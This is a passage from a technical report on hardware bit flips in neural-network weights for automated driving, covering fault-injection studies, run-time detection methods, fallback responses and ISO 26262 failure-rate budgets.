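PVF also averages over both faults and inputs. A value of 0.4% could mean that one flip in 250 makes every answer wrong, or that every flip makes one answer in 250 wrong. For a web service, the two cases may do about the same harm. If cars keep a corrupted weight for a whole drive, the first case would leave a few of the affected cars without working perception, while the second would cause occasional errors in all of them. Testers should therefore run many inputs for each fault and report how the harm varies between faults.

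The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of faults. Of the seven images that Ruospo and colleagues used, a crowded picture of horses produced the most harmful results in every layer. The sampling formula covers only the choice of faults, so injecting more faults does not make seven images representative of a road network.

A closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs move the vehicle and so change its next inputs, comes closer to measuring danger. Schmedding and colleagues corrupted a weight in a part of a driving network that is used only during left turns. Four of the five points in the network's planned path stayed correct, but the simulated car still turned too widely and hit a wall. The fault would have appeared harmless in a test on a straight road, so the scenarios need to exercise every function of the network, with the corrupted weight left in place throughout.

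A fault-injection campaign that records the closest distance to another vehicle, as well as collisions, can detect a loss of safety that a count of collisions alone can miss. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compares 8,695 unaltered simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights with 9,661 in which the information passing from perception to control was altered. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in angle significantly raised the odds of a collision. Shifting the perceived positions of objects in a straight line did not, but it significantly reduced the closest distance to another vehicle.

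Running the software on the vehicle's actual type of computer adds realism but takes longer. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) runs the driving software on NVIDIA Jetson boards connected to a simulated world. Bit flips in the control software did the most harm and flips in perception the least. Those flips were in registers, which hold values only briefly, so the order may be different for stored weights. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that each run takes 12 minutes and that preparing each type of fault by hand takes an engineer 12 hours. They use a language model to write the test scenarios, which cuts the preparation to an estimated 10 minutes. The runs still take as long as before, and 270,000 of them would occupy one test rig for about six years.

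### Random and chosen faults in simulated driving

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu with a tool called DriveFI. They measured safety as

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

where *d*_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is how far it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while *δ* is positive.

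Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no safety hazard. About 1.9% silently changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, but the car recovered each time. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software. By the 3/*n* rule, zero hazards in 5,000 injections gives an upper bound of 0.06%, or about one in 1,700, on the share of faults that are hazardous.

DriveFI can also search for dangerous faults. A statistical model predicts how a given fault would change the car's motion a moment later, and the tool selects faults that would reduce a positive *δ* to zero or below. Testing all 98,400 of Jha and colleagues' candidate faults would have taken 615 days. The search selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards when injected. The hazards were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, another car had just cut in, reducing *δ* from 20 metres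 to 2, when the fault raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6.

The difference between zero and 460 is probably due to the type of fault as well as the search. The reported figures for the random runs are for single-bit flips, while the candidate faults forced a software module's output to its minimum or maximum. If all 460 came from the list of 98,400, 5,000 random picks from that list should have included about 23 of them.

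DriveFI's results also do not cover corrupted weights in memory, because Jha and colleagues assumed that SECDED protected the memory. They explain that the software recalculates its outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a momentary error has little time to affect the car. A wrong weight would affect every recalculation.

Schmedding and colleagues did corrupt stored weights, in OpenPilot and in Learning by Cheating, a research system for fully autonomous driving. Both drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Besides random weights, the researchers targeted those that contribute most to the network's accuracy, which they ranked by

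*I* = (*g* × *w*)²

where *w* is the weight and *g* is its gradient, a measure of how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's error. They counted a hazard when the car followed another too closely or went too far out of its lane at speed.

| Location of the double flip | OpenPilot follows too closely | OpenPilot leaves its lane | Learning by Cheating leaves its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
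| No fault | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any weight, at random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| One of the 500 top-ranked weights | 3.3% | 8.8% | 12% |
| One of the 50 top-ranked weights | 7.9% | 16.3% | 14% |

Random faults caused hazards in 2.6% of these OpenPilot runs and in none of DriveFI's 5,000 runs. The systems and scenarios differed, but a likely reason for much of the gap is that each corrupted weight in the OpenPilot runs stayed in place for the whole drive.

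Every hazard in Learning by Cheating ended in a crash, while OpenPilot crashed in at most 0.5% of runs. OpenPilot's safety checks returned control to the driver in about a fifth of the runs with faults. Schmedding and colleagues treat these handovers as successful protection, which assumes the driver is paying attention.

### Two flips, chosen and timed

Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended this work with a method called STAFI, which chooses both the bits and the moment. It has four steps:

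1. Rank OpenPilot's weights with the same importance formula, using recorded drives, and keep the top 100.
2. Try flipping the upper 16 bits of each of these weights, one at a time. Keep the flip that moves the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forwards for unwanted acceleration or sideways for unwanted steering.
3. Leave that flip in place and search for another in the same way.
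4. During a simulated drive, switch to the corrupted weights when the situation is already risky, for example when the car is less than 2.5 seconds behind a slower one or is close to the edge of its lane.

The researchers ran OpenPilot 0.8.9 in CARLA in four scenarios. The car always began at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. Depending on the scenario, the car then followed a curve, slowed for a junction, stopped for an obstacle, or had another vehicle cut in front of it. They ran each scenario 20 times with each of five types of fault, for a total of 400 runs of up to a minute each.

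| Bits flipped | Moment | Follows too closely | Leaves its lane | Hits the car ahead | Hits something to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Risky | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| In the 20 top-ranked weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| In the 20 top-ranked weights | Risky | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Found by search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
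| Found by search | Risky | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Most of the effect comes from the search for bits. Choosing a risky moment added 11 percentage points to the rate of following-distance hazards and 8 to the rate of lane departures, and reduced the average time to a hazard from 6.5 seconds to 3.6. Steering faults were especially likely to cause a hazard, and those meant to turn the car right took it out of its lane in all 80 runs.

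Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the best alternative. This figure matches the ratio of two sums. STAFI's two hazard rates add up to 118.25 percentage points, while those for random flips in the 20 top-ranked weights at random moments add up to 4. One of those 4 percentage points also occurred without any fault.

The alternatives were also weaker than they needed to be, because they flipped only sign bits. As the earlier examples showed, a sign flip in a floating-point weight is mild compared with a flip in a high exponent bit, and STAFI's search could choose either. When Zhao and colleagues flipped sign bits in the 50 top-ranked weights, the two hazard rates were 0% and 1%. Schmedding and colleagues, who did not flip only sign bits, had measured 7.9% and 16.3% for weights ranked in the same way, though in a different scenario. Comparing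 STAFI with random flips in high exponent bits would have been fairer and would have shown how much the search adds.

Working ECC would probably stop the faults that STAFI found. The search, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, does not require both flipped bits to be in the same protected word. SECDED would correct both flips if they were in different words and report an error if they were in the same word. The results therefore apply to computers without ECC, or to an attacker who can get past it.

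The researchers repeated part of the experiment on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. They used two scenarios and searched only for bit flips that cause acceleration, which gave 40 runs. The car followed too closely in 35% of these, left its lane in 50% and hit the car ahead in 27.5%. The corresponding figures for acceleration faults in the older version, across all four scenarios, were 60%, 32.5% and 43.75%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the scenarios differ, but they show that the redesign did not remove the problem.

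All these results come from simulation, and Zhao and colleagues leave tests on real vehicles to future work. The 400 runs repeat a limited set of chosen faults many times, so they show how reliably those faults cause harm but not how many such faults exist.

### What average-case and worst-case results prove

Random injection is an average-case test that estimates how likely an accidental fault is to do harm. Engineers can multiply this probability by the bit-flip rate to get harmful faults per hour. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the injected faults and the driving conditions in the test match those in real use. Random injection can also easily miss a few critical bits among millions.

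A search such as STAFI tests the worst case. One success proves that a critical fault exists, but the search chooses which faults to inject, so multiplying STAFI's 76% success rate by a bit-flip rate would not give the probability of an accident. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it may cover only a small part of the model and a better method might find a critical fault elsewhere. STAFI, for example, examined only 100 of OpenPilot's millions of weights.

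Suppose a search finds 100 bits in a network, any one of which would cause a crash if flipped. At the flip rate given earlier, they contribute 0.48 FIT in total without ECC, about a twentieth of a 10 FIT budget. If these were the only such bits, the accidental risk might be acceptable. But an attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one of them, so the safety case would also have to show that no attacker can access them.

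Testers can narrow the gap between the two kinds of result by testing every bit in the most dangerous position, the top of the exponent. Ruospo and colleagues found that all the harmful faults in their networks were in the exponent bits. OpenPilot's convolution layers have 5.8 million top exponent bits, so at 0.2 seconds per image, one server could test all of them on one image in about two weeks. Testers could then run the worst faults in closed-loop tests.

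Any such result applies to one version of a network. Ruospo and colleagues warn that even a small change, such as an update to the weights, could alter it. A manufacturer that releases a new model every month would need a campaign short enough to repeat for each release.

### Applying the method to military platforms

The closed-loop experiments described here used simulated cars, so we can only infer what their results mean for drones and weapons. The same procedure applies, but fault-injection tests of military systems need their own measures of harm, such as identifying the wrong object as a target or leaving a permitted area. Testers also cannot assume that a driver will take over, and a remote operator may have a delayed picture or no link.

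Altitude makes the sampling problem worse. A surveillance drone at 6,000 metres is exposed to about 70 times as many neutrons as a car at sea level. If its designer applied the same 10 FIT budget to a network the size of OpenPilot's, without ECC, the budget would allow about 30 critical bits instead of 2,100. To support a claim that the network stays within that limit, random sampling would need nearly 19 million injections with no critical result, or about 36 years of one-minute simulations on a single machine.

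## Detecting and containing corrupted parameters at run time

Fault injection estimates how many bit flips would do harm. To stop those flips from causing accidents, engineers add checks that run while the vehicle is in use. They also decide what the vehicle should do when a check raises an alarm.

Most checks cover either the stored weights or the arithmetic, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. A hash of the weights depends only on what is in memory, so it can stay correct for years on a chip whose multipliers give wrong answers. Comparing the outputs of duplicate processors reveals a bad multiplier in either one, but if both loaded their weights from the same corrupted copy, their outputs will match and the comparison will miss the corruption.

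### ECC with memory scrubbing

When ECC corrects a flipped bit, the program receives the right value, but on some systems the wrong bit stays in memory. If another bit in the same word flips later, SECDED can only report the error. Scrubbing hardware prevents this build-up by reading through the whole memory at regular intervals and writing the corrected words back.

Scrubbing helps most in computers that run for a long time. Without it, the number of words hit by two separate neutrons grows with the square of the running time. Over 1,000 hours without a restart, an hourly scrub would cut that number by a factor of about 1,000. Scrubbing therefore helps a satellite a lot but adds little in a car that reloads its weights every day.

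Neither measure helps if software or a maintenance tool writes a wrong value. Some attacks have also produced triple bit flips that got past ECC. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ECC uses 10% to 20% more memory and lowers performance by 2% to 3%.

*SANAI* avoids the extra memory by storing the check bits in the lowest bit of the 8-bit weights, which slightly reduces their precision. With 14 check bits for every 112 bits of data, it corrected every error in tests on 10,000 random blocks with one flipped bit and 10,000 with two. Another design in the same study detected every flip in the second-highest bit but missed flips in the sign bit, which change an integer's value the most. An assessor should therefore ask for detection rates by bit position, since an average would hide a gap like this.

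### Hashes of the stored weights

A hash is a short number calculated from a long file. The developer calculates a hash of the clean weights and puts it in the signed model file. The vehicle's computer recalculates the hash from the copy of the weights in memory and compares it with the developer's value. A common 32-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in 4.3 billion, but an attacker can choose changes that leave the checksum the same. If attacks are a concern, the engineer needs a cryptographic hash and must store the reference value in memory that the attacker cannot write to.

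*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reviews several schemes that take less computation than a full hash. RADAR keeps a 2-bit signature for each group of weights, so some corrupted groups will still match by chance. ACCHashtag hashes only the layers most vulnerable to attack. NeuroPots plants decoy weights that an attacker's search is likely to pick, which adds 9.7% to running time and lowers accuracy by 1.4%. For a network of a few tens of megabytes, a full hash takes so little computation that there is little reason to accept these gaps.

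A hash of the weights also misses changes to the program. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps (points where a program chooses between two paths) in a mathematics library. Only 85 of the changes lowered a classifier's accuracy without a crash or a timeout, but a weight hash would have missed them all. The code and its libraries therefore need hashes too. The check also has to read the copy that the accelerator uses. A processor that hashes main memory will not detect a flip in the accelerator's own buffers, and it may miss one in main memory if it reads from its cache.

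### Comparing the weights after every layer

Zheng and colleagues' system, SAVE, compares the weights in a graphics processor's memory with a second copy held by the main processor. When the graphics processor finishes a layer, it sends back that layer's weights to be checked while it works on the next layer. If the weights differ, the system restarts the calculation from the faulty layer. SAVE keeps the most sensitive temporary values in a small area of reliable memory and checks the rest by their range or by partial recalculation.

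In simulated tests, SAVE kept a classifier and a decision-making network accurate with up to 4,096 flipped bits, while three flips cut the unprotected network's accuracy below 5%. It added less than 9% to the running time on average. The number of flips is less impressive than it sounds, because an exact comparison detects one wrong bit as surely as 4,096, and the flips were adjacent in 32-bit numbers, so they affected only about 128 values. SAVE also held accuracy to within 1% when flips were scattered in a pattern based on satellite data.

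The overhead rose to 10–15% with the 16-bit and 8-bit numbers that vehicles often use. SAVE also needs 20% more main-processor time and enough memory for a second copy of the model.

For SAVE, Zheng and colleagues optimistically assume that no bits flip in the main processor's copy of the weights, in the graphics processor's registers and caches, or in 6 MB of its memory. They tested SAVE on NVIDIA's Orin, an embedded computer whose main and graphics processors share the same DRAM, so a fault could corrupt either copy. If a bit flipped in the main processor's copy, SAVE would raise an alarm but might then overwrite the good weights with the corrupted ones. A hash of each copy would show which one to trust.

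Zheng and colleagues scored ECC at 0% accuracy whenever two bits flipped in a word, because the program stops. In a vehicle with a working backup, a stopped program is much less dangerous than a silent error.

### Limits on activation values

The simplest protection inside the network is a limit on how large an activation can be. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) introduced a well-known version called Ranger in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. They ran a fifth of the training data through a network, recorded the largest output of each activation function, and capped later values at that level. They applied the same caps to the pooling steps that followed.

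In tests on eight networks, Ranger made faults 3 to 50 times less likely to corrupt the output, with about 0.5% more calculation. In one steering network, a fault changed the angle from 157 degrees to −46, and Ranger restored it to 157. But the experiments used momentary single-bit flips in arithmetic results, and Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC protected the memory, so the results do not apply to corrupted stored weights.

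For *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Geissler, Qutub and colleagues flipped sign and exponent bits in stored 32-bit floating-point weights and left each fault in place for 1,000 images. The table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly without the fault but wrongly with it.

| Network | Flips | No protection | Values capped (Ranger) | Values set to zero |
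|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 11.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 10 | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet | 1 | 10.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |

Setting out-of-range values to zero worked much better than capping them, probably because one wrong weight distorts a whole feature map, the grid of values that marks where a feature appears in the picture. Capping leaves much of the map at its maximum, so later layers receive a strong false feature, whereas zeroing removes the feature, a loss the network can usually tolerate.

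These figures don't apply to 8-bit integers, because nearly all the harmful weight faults came from flips in the top exponent bit, which integers don't have. In the earlier worked example, a flipped sign bit in an integer weight left the layer's total at 0.26, well within any sensible limit. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit numbers but did not test it.

Transformers need limits in more places, because an error can spread through the linear layers of the attention blocks, which combine information from the whole picture. *Global Clipper* adds limits to those layers and sets out-of-range values to zero. Its abstract reports that this reduced faulty outputs to 0%, but the detailed results show this only for flips in temporary values. With flips in the weights of one detector, up to about 3% of outputs were still faulty. A second detector needed both zeroing and capping,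 so settings for one network may not suit another. The tests used one or ten flips in 32-bit numbers, and each fault lasted for a single image.

Tighter limits catch more faults but may alter normal behaviour. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe FitAct, which sets a separate limit for each neuron. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that a tuned limit can fall below values that occurred in training. In one classifier, 5 of 50,000 fault-free images produced values above even Ranger's loose limits. Capping those values did no measurable harm. But if each such image triggered an alarm, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce a false alarm every five or six minutes on average.

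*BARE-AI* (2026) monitors the distribution of activations in each layer, including how many are zero and how spread out they are. Its circuits add less than 4% to the chip's area and about 10% to the running time. When a layer looks abnormal, the system moves suspect weights towards the layer's usual statistics. The adjusted weights are only guesses at the original values, so reloading a clean copy is better when one is available.

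### Checksummed matrix arithmetic

A network's main operation is multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Checksummed arithmetic, also called algorithm-based fault tolerance, calculates the sum of each row of the result in two ways.

Suppose the input matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The check computes the same totals from the row sums of the weights, 11 and 15, since 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit turns the 50 into 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the check detects the error.

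Now suppose the weight 8 changes to 0 in memory before the calculation. The rows of the result then add up to 25 and 61. If the computer works out the weights' row sums from the corrupted copy, it gets 11 and 7, which also give 25 and 61, so the check passes. The check catches the error only if the developer stored the correct sums, 11 and 15, in advance. With stored sums, one check can cover both the weights and the arithmetic.

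With integers, the two totals must match exactly if the check uses the full sums before any rounding or scaling. This suits 8-bit vehicle accelerators. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the engineer has to choose a tolerance. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured these differences for the 16-bit bfloat16 format and set the tolerance to give one false alarm in a million multiplications. The check then caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance, and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. All the flips were in finished results, so the figures do not show how well the method detects other faults.

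Khosla also cites Ma and colleagues, who tested the check on 15 data-centre machines known to corrupt results silently. It missed the corruption on 14 of them, apparently because the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

One false alarm in a million multiplications is still too many for a vehicle. A network with 50 multiplications per frame, at 30 frames a second, would raise a false alarm about every 11 minutes. The engineer could raise the tolerance, which would miss more faults, or wait for alarms in several frames, which would delay the response. For square matrices with 4,096 rows, the check adds less than 0.1% to the number of operations, though using more precise numbers for the check makes each of its operations slower.

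### Known-answer tests and hardware self-tests

The known-answer test described earlier checks that the network's outputs on stored images match those from healthy hardware. It covers the weights, the arithmetic and the program together. It works best when the computer compares the raw scores bit by bit, because many faults change the scores without changing the top class. Exact comparison requires the hardware to give identical results every time. Khosla found that one graphics card did so in all 44 cases tested, but warns against assuming the same of other hardware or software versions.

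The main drawback of a known-answer test is the accelerator time it takes. At 30 frames a second, 33 milliseconds are available per image, and Chen and colleagues quote 25.5 for one object detector. If tests used all the remaining time, a set of 80 images would take about nine seconds, which is too slow for the main defence against a sudden fault. The test can still find faults that other checks miss, though it will usually miss a backdoor.

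In a hardware self-test, the chip feeds fixed patterns through its circuits and compares the results with stored ones, without running the network. A start-up test can cover most of the chip because nothing else is running, but testing the memory overwrites its contents, so the computer has to load the weights afterwards. While the vehicle is driving, the computer can test one core at a time during short gaps in its work. Testing a warm chip is worthwhile because some of the defects described earlier appear only at higher temperatures. Defects that depend on a particular sequence of instructions can still escape both kinds of self-test.

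### Duplicate processors and different models

In lockstep computation, two processors execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs. Duplicating the processor roughly doubles the circuitry. Designers often delay one processor by a few clock cycles so that a voltage dip does not disturb both at the same step. With three processors, the two that agree can override a faulty one, but this takes about three times the circuitry of a single processor. Running the network twice on one accelerator needs no extra hardware and catches momentary faults, but a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer both times.

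The designer should store the weights in two places, load them separately and check each copy against the signed hash, so that a corrupted copy does not reach both channels. This does not help if the developer's file was already wrong when it was signed, and even three processors would then produce the same wrong answer.

A different second model avoids that problem if its developers trained and stored it separately. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a safety channel monitors the primary one. The study identifies the computation required as a key obstacle and proposes a simpler monitor, which detected speed and position errors large enough to be dangerous. Small checking networks can also add little computation. Yan and colleagues cite an overhead of 9.1% for one such network, DeepDyve, on a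 set of small images.

As with separate sensors, the monitor has to ignore some disagreements between healthy models. If two healthy models disagreed in 1% of frames, the monitor would record 18 disagreements a minute at 30 frames per second. But a monitor that ignores brief disagreements may miss a fault that causes only brief errors.

### Testing the protections

| Protection | Fault to inject | What to record |
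|---|---|---|
| ECC and scrubbing | One, two and three flips in a word | Corrections, reports and silent errors |
| Weight hash | One flip in each copy of the weights | Time to the alarm |
| Activation limits | Lasting flips, in the vehicle's own number format | Share of harmful flips that remain |
| Checksummed arithmetic | Wrong results and wrong weights, separately | Detection by bit position, and false alarms |
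| Known-answer test | Harmful faults from earlier injection campaigns | Share that change a stored output |
| Duplicate processors | A flip in one channel, then the same flip in both | Which other check catches the shared flip |
| Second model | Corrupted weights during simulated drives | Time to the alarm, and false alarms per hour |
| Hardware self-test | Circuit faults in a simulation of the chip | Share detected |

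The tester also has to confirm that each alarm can go off. *SANAI* ran its checkers on weights without the hidden check bits and got an alarm on all 100 images, which ruled out a checker that always reports "no fault". Khosla found an error of this kind in the study's own analysis software. When a fault was so large that the difference between the totals was not a finite number, the software could count it as undetected. This error lowered some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points.

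### How often to check

OpenPilot's main network has about 5.8 million 32-bit weights, or 23 MB. At 1 GB a second, reading them all takes 23 milliseconds. Suppose that the computer hashes them at regular intervals. In the worst case, a weight flips just after the computer has read it. The fault then goes undetected until the end of the next check, so

longest time to detect = interval between checks + time to read the weights.

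The table compares two intervals for a hazard that appears 1.3 seconds after the fault, which was the average time in the fastest group of simulated OpenPilot runs.

| | Check every 100 ms | Check every second |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1 GB/s used | 23% | 2.3% |
| Average time to detect | 62 ms | 512 ms |
| Longest time to detect | 123 ms | 1,023 ms |
| Shortest time left before the hazard | 1,177 ms | 277 ms |
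| Distance travelled in that time at 35 mph | 18 m | 4 m |

After detection, copying clean weights and hashing them again takes 46 milliseconds, and the network then needs up to 67 more to receive and process a new frame. If checks run every 100 milliseconds, the car has correct outputs again with more than a second to spare, but if they run every second, it may have only about 0.16 seconds left, which is too little to brake or steer away from the hazard. The 1.3 seconds is an average, so some hazards appear sooner.

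In these simulations, a hazard did not always lead to a collision, and when it did, the collision came later. When Zhao and colleagues used search to choose and time the faults, hazards occurred after 3.6 seconds on average and accidents after 5.1 seconds. A late correction may therefore still prevent a crash, but a safety case should not depend on it.

The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to a possible hazard if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and respond within this interval, which becomes difficult for larger models. Reading seven billion 8-bit weights at 1 GB a second would take seven seconds, so the computer would need much faster memory access or a check on each layer as it runs.

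### Reload, switch, slow down or stop

Geissler and colleagues estimate the probability of a loss as

probability of a fault × [(1 − probability of detection) + (1 − probability of mitigation)].

If a vehicle detects 99% of harmful faults but its response works only 95% of the time, about 6% of the faults still lead to a loss, and most of those are failures of the response. (The formula slightly overstates the total, because it counts faults that escape both steps twice.)

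The best response to a wrong weight is to reload it from a clean copy, if that copy passes its own hash check. During the reload, the car can follow its last planned path for a frame or two. If the same memory address fails again, the cell is probably damaged and the computer should stop using it. Reloading does not help when the arithmetic hardware is faulty, so the computer has to move the work to another accelerator. That accelerator should already be running, because starting it and loading its weights could take too long.

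If the car has no full replacement for the failed network, it can slow down, which shortens its stopping distance and gives a simpler backup more time to react. Braking to a stop from 30 metres per second (67 mph) at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. The car has to keep steering and avoiding obstacles throughout, so even an emergency stop requires some perception that does not depend on the failed network. A stationary car in a motorway lane or a tunnel is also a danger, so a good backup would try to reach the hard shoulder.

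Handing control to the driver is slower still. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) injected faults into OpenPilot's inputs and found that alerts came 2.71 to 6.08 seconds before a hazard on average. This was longer than the average reaction time it used for comparison, but a hazard that appears after 1.3 seconds leaves the driver much less time.

### When stopping is not safe

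Geissler and colleagues assume that a detected but uncorrectable error affects only availability, because the system can repeat the calculation, switch to another classifier or stop. That is reasonable for a slow vehicle on a quiet road, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, and at 250 metres a second it covers half a kilometre during a two-second restart. Its flight controls should therefore keep working without the neural network for long enough to reach a landing site. A small multirotor drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts, and landing immediately could put it in a crowd or in the sea.

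Public evidence on how military platforms respond to corrupted neural networks is scarce, so this paragraph is inference. A ground vehicle that stops under fire becomes an easy target. A drone that turns back may need satellite navigation or a radio link that the enemy is jamming. If the network that identifies targets may be corrupted, refusing to fire is usually the safer choice for an attack drone, but on a ship under missile attack it could get the crew killed. A single "safe state" for the whole platform will rarely be enough, so the designer has to choose a fallback for each function and each phase of a mission.

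An enemy may also trigger the fallback deliberately. If a drone returns home after every detected error, an attacker can end its mission by causing such errors, as in the earlier attacks on graphics cards. The fallback needs enough independent hardware to continue the most important functions during repeated alarms. It also needs a limit on how many times the computer reloads before it stops relying on the affected channel.

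## What road-vehicle safety assurance checks

Assessors check road vehicles against safety standards and approval rules. Standards such as ISO 26262 describe how engineers should show that a system is safe. Carmakers follow them largely because customers and courts expect it, whereas approval rules are law. Several of these documents apply to corrupted parameters, but each covers only part of the problem, such as how often the memory fails or how accurate the network is while its weights are intact.

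### ISO 26262: random hardware faults

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. It separates systematic faults, such as a design mistake that appears in every car, from random hardware faults, such as a bit flip, whose rate engineers can estimate.

The analysis starts with safety goals, for example that the car must not brake hard without a reason. Engineers give each goal an ASIL by judging how badly people could be hurt, how often the driving situation occurs, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Some functions are rated QM instead of getting an ASIL, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. This can happen in driver assistance, where the analysis assumes that the driver will step in. The hardware targets below do not apply to QM functions, even those that rely on a neural network.

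For a goal with an ASIL, engineers sort hardware faults by their effect:

- **Safe fault:** it cannot violate the goal. A flip in the lowest bit of a weight is usually safe.
- **Single-point fault:** it violates the goal on its own, in a part that no safety mechanism covers. A critical flip in memory without ECC belongs here.
- **Residual fault:** it violates the goal because it gets past the mechanism that covers the part, like a triple flip that SECDED miscorrects.
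- **Latent fault:** it does no harm alone, and neither the system nor the driver notices it, but it leaves the car exposed to a second fault. A broken ECC circuit that no longer reports errors is an example.

Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and λ_SPF, λ_RF and λ_L the rates of single-point, residual and latent faults. Then

single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ

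latent fault metric = 1 − λ_L / (λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

The standard also limits the average probability per hour, over the vehicle's life, that random hardware failures violate the goal.

| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) |
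| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |

These targets are only recommendations at ASIL B, and ASIL A has none. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how engineers estimate the hourly rate with a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to a failure) or a Markov model (which tracks how a system moves between working and failed states).

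Li and colleagues applied the 10 FIT limit to the chip that runs the network, but the standard sets that limit for the whole safety goal, so the chip has to share the 10 FIT with the sensors, the power supply and the brake controller.

One worked example in the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* omits the quantitative evaluation, on the grounds that the standard requires it only at higher integrity levels. An assessor who sees this argument should check the ASIL of the original safety goal, because engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two independent channels and develop each to a lower level, but the hardware must still meet the ASIL D targets.

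### A budget that passes on paper

Take a network with 186 megabits of weights, about the size of OpenPilot's main network, in memory without ECC. Assume a flip rate of 100 FIT per megabit, a round number that is well below both of the rates quoted earlier for on-chip memory. The weights then have a raw rate of

186 × 100 = 18,600 FIT.

A tester injects 9,604 random single-bit flips and finds no critical fault. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate of critical flips is

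18,600 × 3 / 9,604 ≈ 5.8 FIT.

That is under 10 FIT, and the single-point fault metric for this memory is 1 − 5.8/18,600, or 99.97%. On paper, the weights meet both targets without any ECC.

Scaling a raw rate in this way is normal practice. Vasu and Guruvareddiar, in *AI based Media Functional Safety and Reliability verification in Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describe how engineers multiply each component's error rate by a vulnerability factor, which depends on the chip's design and its workload, and add up the results. The outcome depends heavily on what the engineer measures and what the engineer assumes:

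| Treatment of the 18,600 FIT | Rate that counts against the budget | Single-point fault metric | Under 10 FIT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ECC, every flip assumed critical | 18,600 FIT | 0% | No |
| ECC that handles 99% of flips, the rest assumed critical | 186 FIT | 99% | No |
| ECC that handles 99.9% of flips, the rest assumed critical | 18.6 FIT | 99.9% | No |
| No ECC, no critical fault in 9,604 injections | 5.8 FIT | 99.97% | Yes |
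| No ECC, one critical fault in 9,604 injections | 9.2 FIT | 99.95% | Yes |
| No ECC, two critical faults in 9,604 injections | 12.2 FIT | 99.93% | No |

The unprotected memory passes and the protected one fails only because the first assessment used tests of the network and the second assumed the worst case. An engineer can't multiply the two reductions either, because the silent errors that remain after SECDED involve at least three flipped bits in a word, and 9,604 single flips provide no evidence about those.

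The fifth row shows that the tester can find a critical fault and still meet the target. At 100 FIT per megabit, a budget of 10 FIT allows 100,000 critical bits, so 100 known ones would use only a thousandth of it.

Faults that need two particular bits to flip add practically nothing to this budget, because the chance of both flipping independently during the same one-hour drive is about 1 in 10²⁶. Zhao and colleagues consider double flips representative of realistic faults in DRAM, but one event can flip a particular pair only if it affects both bits together, for instance because they are neighbours. The pairs that their search found would also add practically nothing, however dangerous they were in simulation. That is a fair result for accidental flips, but the budget leaves out an attacker who has done the same search and flips those bits deliberately.

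Several other weaknesses are easier to fix. The assumed flip rate matters most, because with the same test results the bound would exceed 10 FIT at any rate above 172 FIT per megabit. At the two rates quoted earlier, 450 and 4,800 FIT per megabit, the bound would be 26 and 279 FIT. The designer is also unlikely to allot the whole 10 FIT to the weights. If they get 1 FIT, the tester needs 55,800 injections without a critical result.

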